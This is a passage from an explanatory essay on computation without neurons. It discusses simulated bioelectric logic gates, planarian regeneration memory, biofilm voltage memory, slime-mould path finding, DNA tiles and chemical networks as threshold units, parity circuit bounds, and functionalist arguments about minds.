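Signals in a body are often brief, so Manicka and Levin also trained a larger AND gate whose inputs they set only for the first moment. It has 28 cells: two inputs, one output and 25 cells in between. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better networks in a population and makes altered copies of them, to choose the wiring, and backpropagation to set the weights and biases. The best network had an average error of about 0.6 mV after 233 generations.

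The input cells in this network fluctuate briefly after release and then settle near the values they were given, so the network stores its inputs as well as combining them. One of its attractors is a repeating cycle with a negative output, although the network was not trained to produce a cycle.

### Recognising a flag

Manicka and Levin also trained a network to recognise a pattern like the French flag, which developmental biologists often use as a simple example of tissue divided into three zones. The 18 input cells form a grid of three rows and six columns. In the correct pattern, the two left columns are hyperpolarised, the two middle columns have an intermediate voltage, and the two right columns are depolarised. Another 25 cells connect the grid to one output cell. The output should be positive for the flag and slightly noisy versions of it, and negative for anything else.

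The search found a good detector after only 11 generations. The task was easier than the 28-cell AND gate because the inputs stayed on, so the network did not have to store them. Manicka and Levin tested the detector on 500 patterns similar to the flag and 500 that were not. They measured each pattern's distance from the flag as the square root of the sum of the squared voltage errors across the input cells. The detector accepted patterns up to about 150 mV from the flag and rejected those from about 350 mV.

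If all 18 cells are wrong by the same amount, a distance of 150 mV means an error of about 35 mV in each, and 350 mV means about 82 mV. If only one cell is wrong, changing it from −80 to +80 mV gives a distance of 160 mV, just past the first limit. The detector thus tolerates small errors everywhere or roughly one large one. (The paper says that the "not flag" patterns used in training shifted each cell by up to about 40 mV. Such shifts can't produce a distance of more than 170 mV, so the actual patterns must have been more distorted than this description suggests.)

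The task is easier than it may sound, because a single threshold unit with negative weights for the left columns and positive weights for the right ones would separate the flag from most random patterns. It would ignore the middle columns, though, because a weighted sum cannot test for an intermediate voltage. The result shows that a network of two-way connections can sort the patterns, but it does not show that sorting them takes more than weighted sums.

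### Why two-way connections make chaining hard

Signals must not flow backwards between connected gates, as described earlier. Most gene circuits and electronic circuits prevent this mainly by design, because their connections run in one direction, but gap junctions carry signals in both directions. Suppose an AND gate feeds a NOT gate to make NAND. When a gap junction joins the output cell of AND to the input cell of NOT, ions and signalling molecules also pass from NOT back into AND. This gives the AND gate an extra input that it did not have during training, so it may settle at the wrong voltage, and NOT will then process the wrong value.

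Manicka and Levin dealt with this by putting a layer of cells, called a bridge, between the two gates. They left the trained AND and NOT gates unchanged and trained only the bridge until the whole circuit computed NAND. In principle, the same method works for longer circuits. But one NAND gate does not show how the method scales, because each new connection may need its own bridge, and in a long chain disturbances from the bridges could add up.

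*Muscle-Cell-Based "Living Diodes"* (2017) describes another way to make signals run in one direction, using living heart muscle cells patterned in the laboratory beside cells that cannot fire. The muscle cells can pass a pulse into the non-firing cells, but a stimulus that starts at the non-firing end has no firing cells to carry it forward. Heart muscle cells do, however, resemble neurons in that they can fire.

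A connection that responds the same way to positive and negative voltage differences can compute XOR, because its response shows whether the voltages at its two ends differ. The University of Valencia (2025) describes such a connection, made of two artificial ion pores joined in opposite directions. The pores aren't living tissue, but the group says that calcium, sodium and potassium channels and the junctions between cells show similar electrical behaviour.

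### How much the simulation shows

BEN shows that equations based on ordinary cell physics can implement logic. The equations leave out much of what real cells do and include some things real cells may not do.

The voltages are one problem. Ordinary cells usually rest between −10 and −90 mV, and even a neuron's spike peaks well below +80 mV. At typical concentrations, sodium entering a cell can't raise its voltage above about +60 or +70 mV. A narrower range, such as −70 mV for 0 and −20 mV for 1, might also work. But in BEN, positive voltages open gap junctions and negative voltages close them, so a network whose cells always stay negative would behave differently and need new weights.

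The weights are a bigger problem because a junction in BEN may have a negative weight, meaning that a signal from a neighbour lowers the level of the signalling molecule in the receiving cell. A real gap junction only lets molecules flow from higher to lower concentration, so it can't have a negative weight by itself. Manicka and Levin treat the whole process as diffusion plus reactions that make or destroy the molecule, so a negative weight presumably stands for a reaction inside the receiving cell. But a cell with six neighbours may then need six separately adjustable reactions, each responding to molecules from a different junction, and the model does not include a mechanism for this.

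Manicka and Levin reply to several objections in the paper:

- Backpropagation is only a convenient way to find working networks, and they do not claim that organisms use it. Evolution, or changes in channels and junctions during an animal's life, could find them instead.
- BEN represents the principles of a generic bioelectric network. Modellers can represent particular cell types by changing the properties of the channels.
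- Weights and biases are not special to artificial neural networks, because in BEN they describe gap junctions and cells. They accept that this resemblance might also mean something about computation in general.

The first reply is sound, because a working set of weights exists however someone found it, just as the image-sorting tiles work even though a computer assigned the pixels. But it leaves open whether evolution could find such a network, and whether it has. The second would be more convincing with an example. The third does not answer the question of negative weights.

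*A 'no-brainer' paradigm of intelligence, or how to think without a brain*, a short account for general readers, goes much further. It draws on the idea that any cell can compute and suggests that this ability distinguishes living from non-living things. BEN can't support either claim because its cells are only simulated. Electronic chips are also a counterexample to the second claim, since they compute without being alive.

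Later models represent particular tissues more closely. In *Information integration during bioelectric regulation of morphogenesis of the embryonic frog brain*, Manicka, Pai and Levin (2023) modelled how cells in the frog embryo respond to the distribution of voltage across a sheet of cells, rather than to their own voltage alone. *Field-mediated Bioelectric Basis of Morphogenetic Prepatterning*, a simulation from 2025, adds the electric field that extends through the tissue. *A Comprehensive conceptual and computational dynamics framework for autonomous regeneration* divides a flatworm into 13 segments and proposes that a network similar to Hopfield's, which it describes as a "hypothetical concept", restores their voltages after an injury.

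*Identification of Distinct, Quantitative Pattern Classes from Emergent Tissue-Scale hiPSC Bioelectric Properties* compared voltage patterns simulated by a model with microscope images of human stem cells. The model predicted features of the patterns that appeared when the researchers mixed genetically modified cells. This supports the model's physics, but software, not the cells, recognized the patterns.

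### Two-headed flatworms

The best-known experiments on living tissue use flatworms called planarians. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at both ends. Most of the others looked normal, as if the treatment had not worked, but when the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads:

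| Worm before cutting | Treatment after cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Octanol | 25% two-headed, 72% normal-looking |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Drug that makes cells more negative | 1% two-headed |
| Two-headed | Water | 100% two-headed |
| Two-headed | Drug that makes cells more negative | 34% returned to one head |

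The octanol had left the tissue long before the second cut, so some lasting change must have carried the effect. The normal-looking worms had ordinary heads and tails under the microscope, and the genes that Durant and colleagues checked were active in the usual places. But in the worms that later grew two heads, a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the tail region was depolarised, as the head region normally is. The dye showed only the outermost layers of cells, so we can't tell from it where in the body the pattern is stored.

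The drug results are stronger evidence than the dye results, because Durant and colleagues predicted from the voltage pattern that making the cells more negative would restore one head. This worked in about a third of the worms, which stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin describes this as a rewritable memory and compares it with memory in the brain.

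The worms do have neurons, however, and the nervous system seems to be involved. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), from the same laboratory, reported evidence that nerves set the direction of the body. They cut small rectangles from the sides of worms, where most nerve fibres run across the body instead of along it. All 94 pieces regrew with their head-to-tail axis turned by 90 degrees, in line with the nerves. All 103 pieces of the same shape that included part of a main nerve cord kept the original axis.

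Pietak and colleagues think that nerve fibres carry molecules that determine what grows at a wound. When they blocked one of the motor proteins that move cargo along these fibres, 23 of 47 flatworm pieces failed to grow a head. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that drugs that act on neurotransmitters can also produce worms with no head or two heads. These results don't rule out a role for voltage in other cells, but they mean that the flatworm is not a clear example of a system without neurons.

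By the tests for computing, the flatworm has a memory but has not been shown to do logic. Voltage maps reasonably well to head number, and the reset experiment tested that map in a new situation. But a logic gate must combine at least two inputs, and nobody has measured a truth table. The output is also partly random, since two neighbouring pieces of the same worm can grow different numbers of heads. The stored state of a normal-looking worm therefore sets only the probability of each head number. Manicka and Levin suggest that the worm's bioelectric system records whether the worm was exposed to the gap junction blocker and maps that record to a body shape. Their prototype of BEN roughly reproduced this, but it was still unpublished in 2019.

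### Memory in bacterial films

Bacteria have no nervous system. Many live in biofilms, dense layers of cells attached to a surface. In *Bacillus subtilis* biofilms, cells short of nutrients release potassium ions, which change the voltage of their neighbours and make them release potassium too. The resulting waves coordinate feeding between the middle and the edge of the biofilm, as *Physical communication pathways in bacteria* explains. *Emergence of ion-channel-mediated electrical oscillations in Escherichia coli biofilms* (2025) reports synchronised voltage changes in another species under light stress and identifies the channels responsible.

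Bialecka-Fornal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding membrane potential-based memory within a microbial community*, wrote a pattern into such a biofilm by shining blue light on chosen cells for five seconds. Within minutes these cells became more negative than the cells around them, and they stayed that way for the rest of the experiment, which lasted at least three hours. The effect disappeared when the team deleted the gene for a potassium channel called YugO, or added enough potassium outside the cells to stop potassium from flowing out. According to their model, the light leaves some of the channels permanently open.

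Writing and reading this pattern stores information but does not by itself compute anything. The image of lit cells already contains everything an observer later reads from the biofilm, so it fails the test that the answer must not be in the encoding. Gürol Süel, who led the work, made a similar distinction when he told UC San Diego (2020) that writing memory was "one of the first requirements" for computing with bacterial communities.

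But the experiment has a second part that comes closer to logic. The researchers switched the potassium around the biofilm between a normal and a high concentration, and the two groups of cells reacted in opposite ways. Unexposed cells opened their channels and became more negative. In exposed cells, potassium flowed in through channels that were already open, and they became less negative. The results can be arranged as a truth table:

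| Blue light earlier | High potassium now | Voltage compared with the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | less negative |
| yes | no | more negative |
| no | yes | more negative |
| yes | yes | less negative |

If "more negative" means 1, this is XOR. Bialecka-Fornal and colleagues do not describe it as a gate, and anyone who does so now is choosing the map from voltages to 0 and 1 after seeing the results, so the claim fails the first test. A researcher could easily do better by fixing a voltage threshold in advance and checking it on new biofilms with all four input combinations. Even success would show only that the cells can do this in a laboratory, not that they use XOR in nature. A more basic question is whether any part of the biofilm responds to the result.

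The philosopher Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, argues that researchers rely on an analogy with neurons when they interpret biofilms and flatworms as processing information. Because ion channels carry signals in nerves, researchers look for signalling wherever they find similar channels. Rorot thinks this is a reasonable way to begin, and that experiments on both systems provide some independent support for the interpretation. But the analogy can make scientists overlook other functions of the channels, such as regulating metabolism. It can also become circular if researchers use a property they borrowed from neurons as evidence about neurons.

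Memory alone is weak evidence of computation. ISME (2025) reported that microbial communities can retain the effects of past conditions simply by changing their surroundings, which requires no complex cell physiology.

### Slime moulds in mazes

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no nerves, and it can grow large enough to cover a dish. It feeds through a network of tubes in which its contents flow back and forth. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth let it fill a small maze and put food at two points. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends, and most of it formed a thick tube connecting the food. It took the shorter of two routes when their lengths differed by about a fifth, but could take either when they differed by only about 2 per cent.

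This happens because tubes widen when they carry more fluid and shrink when they carry less. Suppose two tubes of equal capacity connect the food, one twice as long as the other. The flow through each is proportional to its capacity divided by its length, so the short tube carries twice as much. If each tube's capacity then adjusts to match its flow, the short one has twice the capacity and half the length, so it now carries four times as much. The ratio doubles each round until the long tube has practically disappeared. Atsushi Tero and colleagues described the slime mould with equations of this kind in 2007, and in 2012 Vincenzo Bonifaci, Kurt Mehlhorn and Girish Varma proved that a version of the model always converges to the shortest path.

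The rule also produces whole networks. In 2010, Tero and colleagues placed food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo, and the slime mould connected them with a network about as efficient as the real railway and similar in total length. Breaking a link was more likely to cut off part of the slime mould's network than part of the railway.

Maze solving by slime mould meets the tests for computing reasonably well. The walls and the food define the problem, the remaining tube gives the answer, and experimenters can specify this correspondence in advance. The maze does not mark the shortest route, so the slime mould has to find it. The Tokyo experiment shows that the behaviour extends to other layouts. The organism also uses the result, because a short, wide tube lets it feed at both places at once.

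But finding a short path is neither logic nor pattern recognition, and nonliving systems can do it too. Manicka and Levin mention mazes solved by electric current, which divides among the routes according to their resistance. The slime mould differs because its tubes change in response to the flow, so one route eventually replaces the others.

Slime mould has also been used for logic. In 2010, Adamatzky, whose simulated chemical gates appeared earlier, reported experiments in which a crawling piece of slime mould stood for 1 and its absence for 0. In one gate, a piece that arrives alone leaves by the first exit. If two pieces arrive, the second piece has to leave by the second exit. The first exit therefore gives OR and the second exit gives AND. He tested the gates in the laboratory but only simulated joining them into a circuit that adds two bits. The logic comes from the channels he designed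 and the way slime mould moves, so these gates are engineered devices made from a living cell.

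## Whether neural-like features are necessary for computation

Slime-mould gates work because one part of the organism blocks another, but many other systems that compute without neurons have weights and thresholds. One is the simulated tissue that Manicka and Levin trained to act as logic gates. They write that its resemblance to a neural network might mean that computation requires neural-like features, even in systems without neurons. They add that non-neural features may also support computation in brains, where scientists still debate how much glia (brain cells that are not neurons) contribute.

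Manicka and Levin do not develop the first remark, but the argument behind it seems to be this:

1. Systems without nerve cells that compute keep turning out to have weighted inputs and thresholds.
2. This would be a strange coincidence unless computation needed those features.
3. So computation probably needs them.

The first premise rests partly on a biased sample. Murugan, in *Neural computation without neurons*, points out that physical versions of neural computation usually copy a neural network element by element. Only systems that weren't modelled on a brain are useful evidence, which excludes the chemical neuron of 1991, the DNA networks and the perceptgene.

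### Is a DNA tile a threshold unit?

Colliding billiard balls are the easiest case to judge, because a collision does not sum its inputs. Logic tiles are harder to judge. A tile stays in place if two of its sticky ends match and usually falls off if only one does. If m₁ and m₂ each equal 1 when the corresponding end matches and 0 when it does not, the tile stays when m₁ + m₂ ≥ 2, which is the formula of a threshold unit.

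Having the right formula is not enough, though. Of the sixteen possible truth tables for two inputs, a single threshold unit can compute fourteen, all except XOR and XNOR. If matching the table made something a threshold unit, nearly every two-input gate would be one by definition, including the exit of a billiard-ball gate that gives AND. The claim that logic needs neuron-like units would then be close to trivial. (The table becomes more informative as inputs are added. With four inputs, threshold units can compute only 1,882 of the 65,536 tables, or about 3 per cent.)

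For small gates, a better test is whether some physical quantity in the mechanism adds the inputs together and changes the outcome when it passes a threshold. A billiard-ball gate has no such quantity, but a DNA tile does, because the energies of its two bonds add and the tile stays only if their sum outweighs the entropy it loses by attaching. A tile that needs two bonds is therefore a threshold unit, although a very simple one with equal, fixed weights. The site where it lands, which computes XOR, is a small two-layer network: each of the four kinds of tile tests for one pair of inputs, and the two kinds that carry a 1 both lead to the same output.

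This means tile logic is not a clear counterexample, but it does not show that tiles need their threshold to compute. Theorists have asked what tiles could do if a single bond were enough to hold them. Meunier and Woods (2017) proved in *The non-cooperative tile assembly model is not intrinsically universal* that flat, square tiles of this kind cannot simulate a time-limited Turing machine inside a bounded region, however large the region is. This rules out every method that was known for two-bond tiles, but not all others. *A linear bound for the size of the finite terminal assembly* (2024) describes the general question of whether single-bond tiles can compute as still open, although they probably cannot.

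The result depends heavily on the assembly being flat. *Temperature 1 Self-Assembly* (2009) shows that one-bond tiles can simulate any Turing machine if they can grow one layer into the third dimension. In constructions like this, earlier tiles store a bit as an obstacle at one of two heights. A growing row branches to both heights, but the obstacle blocks one branch, so the path the row takes depends on the bit. One-bond tiles also regain this power if they repel one another or are not square, as Meunier and Woods note. Tiles need some way to make growth depend on two conditions at once, such as requiring two bonds or having earlier tiles block later ones.

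Two tiles cannot occupy the same place, whatever their bonds add up to, so an obstacle can block a tile without a weighted sum. Calling the obstacle a strong negative input, like the inhibitory synapse that prevents firing in McCulloch and Pitts's model, would save the premise only by making "weighted sum" broad enough to cover any physical barrier.

### Why so many systems look neural

Under the second premise, the resemblance is a coincidence that needs explaining, and at least three explanations do not imply that computation requires weights and thresholds.

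Ordinary physics produces sums and saturation whether or not anything is computing. *Beyond Silicon* traces the weighted sum to diffusion, which mixes molecules of the same kind, and to conservation laws, which make currents add where they meet at a junction. Responses level off because the number of sites that can respond is limited. A protein's single binding site, for example, is occupied a fraction x/(1 + x) of the time, where x is the concentration of its partner in suitable units. That is 50 per cent at x = 1, 91 per cent at 10 and 99 per cent at 100. A sum followed by a curve that levels off is the usual formula for an artificial neuron, but it also fits many proteins that no one would describe as computing.

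Physical systems also have nonlinear responses quite unlike a neuron's. When two molecules must meet to react, the rate is proportional to the product of their concentrations. In *Chemical Reaction Networks Learn Better than Spiking Neural Networks*, Jaffard and Sbalzarini (2026) analyzed a mathematical model of a chemical network in which each group of input substances acts through the product of its concentrations. They proved that this network can learn a classification task without a hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), whereas the spiking neural network they compared it with needs one. They suspect this is because chemistry multiplies directly, while a neural network has to approximate multiplication with several layers of sums. In simulation, the chemical network also classified handwritten digits more accurately than the spiking one.

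This is good evidence that summing units are unnecessary, but not that all neural-like features are. The model still has "weight species", substances whose concentrations change during learning, though only for groups of inputs whose product exceeds a threshold. It also needs more reactions because it lacks a layer. With ten classes, each selected group of inputs needs 33 reactions.

Neural-like features may also appear in models because modellers choose equations they know how to train. Manicka and Levin called the adjustable quantities in their model tissue "weight" and "bias", as in artificial neural networks. They replaced the usual formula for how a signalling molecule opens ion channels with a simpler S-shaped curve, and they arranged the cells in layers. They defend some of these choices on biological grounds, since many tissues do have layers. But they found their gates with backpropagation,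 which needs smooth equations with adjustable numbers, so it could not have found a gate without these features.

The same tools are also used in chemistry. Lee, Buse and Winfree, in *Differentiable Programming of Indexed Chemical Reaction Networks and Reaction-Diffusion Systems*, describe software that trains the starting concentrations and reaction rates of a simulated mixture much as other programs train a neural network. They call biochemical systems "neural" because these have many tunable parameters and nonlinear dynamics, and can recognise patterns or settle into attractors. This use of the word is reasonable, but a system can fit that description without having any part that adds up its inputs.

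A chemical system's resemblance to a neural network sometimes depends only on how its formula is written. Floyd, Dinner and colleagues, in *Limits on the computational expressivity of non-equilibrium biophysical processes*, modelled a biochemical system as a set of states with random jumps between them. The inputs change how fast certain jumps happen, and the output is the share of time the system spends in a chosen state. They show that, for the same chemistry, the formula for this share can be written either as one polynomial divided by another or in a form that resembles attention, the central operation in current language models.

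Floyd and colleagues also found a limit that has little to do with neurons. If each input drives only one reaction, raising that input while everything else stays fixed can only push an output up or only push it down. The system therefore cannot respond only to a middle range of the input, even with more states. When each input drives two reactions, the response can change direction up to three times. A simulated network of 15 states could then draw a boundary round a cluster of points that it had previously failed to separate. Enzymes that act on several targets are common in cells. Floyd and colleagues compare this gain to adding layers to a neural network, but it comes from an extra connection rather than a threshold.

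### Equations that fit almost anything

The third explanation is mathematical. Dack, Qureshi and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks that approximate arbitrary dynamics*, studied networks made of two kinds of substance. The "executive" substances carry out the behaviour that the designer wants, and "chemical perceptrons" steer them. The concentration y of a perceptron changes at the rate

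dy/dt = γ + sy − y²,

where s is a weighted sum of the executive concentrations plus a constant, and γ is a small positive number. The concentration settles where the right side is 0, which is at

y = ½(s + √(s² + 4γ)).

With γ = 1, a sum of −10 gives a concentration of about 0.1, a sum of 0 gives 1, and a sum of 10 gives about 10.1. The perceptron's concentration is close to zero when its sum is well below zero and close to the sum when it is well above. The perceptrons in turn speed up or slow down production of the executive substances, completing the feedback loop.

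Dack and colleagues proved that such a network can follow any well-behaved system of equations as closely as one likes, over a chosen range of concentrations and a limited time, if it has enough perceptrons and they react fast enough compared with the executive substances. In simulations, three perceptrons were enough for a system with two stable resting points, six for an oscillation, and five for a chaotic food-chain model from ecology. Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge have since trained networks of this kind to change from one behaviour to another as conditions change (*Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours*, 2026).

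Five perceptrons can imitate a food chain, even though a food chain contains no perceptrons. If neural equations can fit almost any behaviour, then a good fit to a cell or tissue is not evidence that it works like a neural network. Evidence would have to come from testing the parts, for example by changing one supposed weight and checking that only the predicted connection changes.

The theorem does not imply that only neural equations work. When the target equations are polynomials, other methods convert them directly into chemical reactions, without training and sometimes with fewer extra substances. Dack and colleagues prefer perceptrons because they also handle non-polynomial equations, and because every network has the same structure, which may make the networks easier to build.

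### What threshold units save

Threshold units are more than a modelling habit, because they greatly reduce the work needed to solve some problems. The standard example is parity. The parity of a row of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so XOR is the parity of two bits.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) includes a simple two-layer circuit of threshold units that computes the parity of n bits. The first layer has n units, and unit k switches on if at least k of the inputs are 1. The second layer is a single unit with a threshold of 1. It adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. For four bits:

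| Number of 1s in the input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold circuit can compute the parity of four bits with five units, while a layer of ANDs followed by one OR needs nine gates. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs have an odd number of 1s, and each needs its own AND because changing any one bit changes the answer. An AND that ignored the last bit, for example, would treat 1000 and 1001 alike, though only 1000 has odd parity. The number of ANDs doubles with every extra bit. For n bits, *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) gives the size of the layer as 2ⁿ⁻¹ in the mirror-image design, a layer of ORs followed by one AND. For 20 bits, the layer has 524,288 gates, while the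 threshold circuit needs 21 units.

Adding layers can reduce the number of gates a circuit needs, but no fixed number of layers keeps the circuit small as the input grows. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with d layers can compute the parity of n bits only if its number of gates grows at least exponentially with the (d − 1)th root of n, even if each gate can take any number of inputs. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) contains a version of the proof that a computer has checked line by line.

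The idea is to fix most of the inputs at random. An input fixed at 0 determines the output of every AND gate it feeds, and an input fixed at 1 does the same for OR gates, so a small circuit with few layers soon loses one layer after another. Parity, however, still depends on every remaining bit, no matter how many are fixed. Eventually the circuit has a gate that can determine the answer from only some of the remaining bits, so the circuit must be wrong for some input.

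Small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers cannot replace threshold units in general, because they cannot compute parity. They can compute it if the number of layers grows with the input. For four bits, the circuit takes the XOR of each pair and then the XOR of the two results, which uses three XORs or twelve NANDs. For 100 bits, 99 XORs in seven rounds are enough. Threshold units are therefore not necessary for parity, but they save time because they need fewer layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before it.

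They also need more precision. In the circuit for 100 bits, unit 50 must distinguish 49 active inputs from 50, a difference of about 2 per cent in its sum, whereas a NAND gate only has to distinguish one active input from two. In a test tube, an error of about 2 per cent in the concentration of one strand would be enough to produce the wrong answer.

### Speed, reuse and private wires

Time is also where the various materials differ most:

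| System | Time for one decision | Reusable? | Parts | Where training took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | About 10 milliseconds | Yes | Often a thousand or more synapses | In the living animal |
| Formose reservoir | Up to 30 minutes | Yes, while the pumps run | 106 measured signals | On a computer, for the readout only |
| *Lac* operon | A large part of a cell generation | Yes | One promoter, a repressor and an activator | Over generations, by natural selection |
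| DNA digit networks | Hours | No | 104 kinds of molecule per image in 2018, about 1,200 strands in 2025 | On a computer in 2018, in the tube in 2025 |
| Logic tiles | A day or more | No | About 100 kinds of tile per circuit | None, since people designed the circuits |
| Image-sorting tiles | 150 hours | No | 917 kinds of tile | On a computer |

A nerve cell makes only one small decision when it fires, while the image-sorting tiles classify a picture of 900 pixels. But the tiles' 150 hours is more than 50 million times as long as the nerve cell's 10 milliseconds, and a whole brain can recognise a picture in a fraction of a second. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is slow even compared with earlier biochemical neural networks, but they value it for being compact and robust.

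A neuron can also fire again within a few milliseconds, because its ion pumps keep the membrane charged. Most of the DNA systems work only once, although heat can recharge some of them.

The other advantage of neurons is that they send signals quickly over long distances. A small molecule in water takes about a tenth of a second to diffuse 10 micrometres, roughly the width of a cell. The time grows with the square of the distance, so a millimetre takes about 17 minutes and a metre about 30 years. An axon carries a spike over a metre in between a hundredth of a second and a second or two. Blood can carry a hormone round the body in about a minute, but it delivers the hormone everywhere, so every message needs its own kind of molecule. DNA circuits have the same problem, so each signal needs its own sequence. Neurons can all send the same kind of pulse and share a few neurotransmitters, because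 an axon delivers its message only to the cells it connects to.

The known history of neurons fits this picture. Single cells combined signals and acted on them for more than two billion years before neurons evolved, and voltage-gated ion channels are also older than neurons. Sponges still have no neurons, but when something disturbs a glass sponge, an electrical signal spreads through its tissue and stops it from pumping water. The signal travels only a few millimetres per second. Manicka and Levin suggest that nerves may have sped up electrical processes that cells were already using. A related idea is that the first nervous systems coordinated movement that neighbouring cells could not manage by themselves in larger bodies.

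Biologists disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice, and about whether the ancestors of sponges had them and lost them. Whichever view is right, living things could compute before neurons evolved. Neurons made it possible to compute quickly across a large body.

### One question, three answers

If "neural" means made of nerve cells, computation clearly does not have to be neural. Electronic chips compute without nerve cells, and so does the *lac* operon, a natural system. The evidence from natural systems is better for logic than for pattern recognition. The clearest non-neural recognisers of large patterns, the DNA networks and the image-sorting tiles, are engineered.

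Computation does not require neuron-like units, and the best evidence is the ordinary chip. In a standard NAND gate, two transistors in series pull the output down to 0 only if both are on. Each transistor has a threshold voltage but only one input, so it does not sum inputs. Chips built this way routinely sort patterns without imitating a neural network. A decision tree, for example, checks one feature of the input at a time and uses no weighted sums. The evidence from chemical and biological systems is less clear, since even the image-sorting tiles add up their bonds.

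Whether a neural-like feature is necessary for computation depends on the feature. Computation needs a nonlinear response, because no linear one can produce AND. It does not need a sharp threshold, since the product xy of two bits is already AND. The argument that a threshold is necessary does hold, approximately, for long computations in noisy materials, which need something close to one. A part that restores weakened signals as it passes them on must have a response that is nearly flat around 0 and around 1, so the response must be steep somewhere in between to get from 0 to 1. The curve 3x² − 2x³ has this shape. It turns an input of 0.9 into 0.97, and a second pass makes it 0.998, while an input of 0.1 falls to 0.03.

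Electronic gates respond in a steep step with flat ends, and so do the DNA units that restore their signals. Billiard-ball computers and the chemical minimum do not, so their errors persist or grow. This response is not specific to neurons, since light switches have it too, and it does not involve weighting or adding inputs.

A system needs adjustable parameters to learn but not to compute, and those parameters need not be the weights on a neuron's inputs. In *Learning without neurons in physical systems*, Stern and Murugan (2022) list three general requirements for learning: a system that responds to stimuli, a property that alters the response, and a rule by which the response changes that property. In one of their examples, the property is the stiffness of the bonds in an elastic network. Each bond softens according to how far it is stretched, and after enough stretching the whole material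 responds differently to force.

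## What non-neural computation implies about minds

Some elastic materials can learn without neurons, but hardly anyone would say that they have minds. Three arguments connecting computation with minds reach conflicting conclusions. One concludes that minds do not need neurons, another that cells and tissues have simple minds, and the third that only nervous systems have minds. Each argument looks different depending on whether "mind" means cognition, which covers abilities such as perceiving, learning, remembering and choosing, or consciousness, which is having experiences such as pain or the look of red. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), treats intelligence as what a system can do, and consciousness as whether being that system feels like anything. In principle, a creature could have one without the other.

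### Minds as organisation

The argument that minds do not need neurons has two premises:

1. Having a mind depends on functional organisation, meaning the way a system's inner states respond to its inputs, affect one another and produce its behaviour.
2. A system without neurons can have the right functional organisation.
3. So a system without neurons can have a mind.

Premise 1 is functionalism. Putnam (1975) defended it in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. About twenty years later, he turned against the theory with his argument about rocks. He had proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, not a physical or chemical state of its brain. He described an organism by a list of states and a table that gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every state and combination of sensory signals. The table does not specify what the states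 consist of.

Putnam thought that only some machine tables could describe a creature that feels pain. In his view, such a creature must prefer some outcomes to others, learn from experience, and have sensors that normally respond to damage. He also required that none of its parts have this kind of organisation on its own, so that a swarm of bees would not count as one suffering animal.

Putnam argued that if pain is a brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all share that state when they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. The same must hold for every other mental state, so one exception would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some state, perhaps hunger, has different physical bases in octopuses and mammals. He conceded that similar structures sometimes evolve independently, since octopus and mammal eyes have almost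 the same structure. Philosophers call the idea that one kind of mental or computational state can occur in different materials multiple realisability.

The octopus is not enough to establish premise 2, because it has about 500 million neurons and so shows at most that minds do not need a mammal's brain. Non-neural systems do provide examples of multiple realisation for computation. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, whose definition Seth quotes, say something is multiply realised when "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". The logic function AND easily meets this standard, since DNA circuits and colliding billiard balls compute it in very different ways.

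Whether minds meet the standard is less clear. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the octopus argument describes mental states loosely and brains in detail. A loose description makes octopus and human hunger similar, but it makes the two brains similar too, and a description detailed enough to distinguish the brains would presumably also distinguish the two kinds of hunger. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies that different mechanisms can converge on the same function even at a fine level of description, citing early vision in different species. This is a good answer to the charge of loose comparison, but the examples all come from animals with neurons.

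If the organisation that matters is a program, premise 2 needs no examples from animals. Any material that supplies NAND gates and memory that can grow could in principle run the program. On this view, the large gap between a tube with 1,200 kinds of DNA strand and a brain with some 86 billion neurons is only a difference in size. Critics of the argument therefore have to show that the relevant organisation is more than a program, or that no organisation is enough.

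### Neurons that take hours

A well-known thought experiment supports the view that material does not matter. Surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Replacing one cell seems unlikely to change experience, and it would be odd if experience faded while the person kept talking as before. Chalmers, who developed the argument in detail, concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious too.

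Suppose instead that the replacements are droplets of DNA circuitry like Cherry and Qian's, and that they can detect and release neurotransmitters and recharge themselves, which no existing circuit can do. Each droplet computes the right output, but it takes 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), while a neuron takes about 10 milliseconds.

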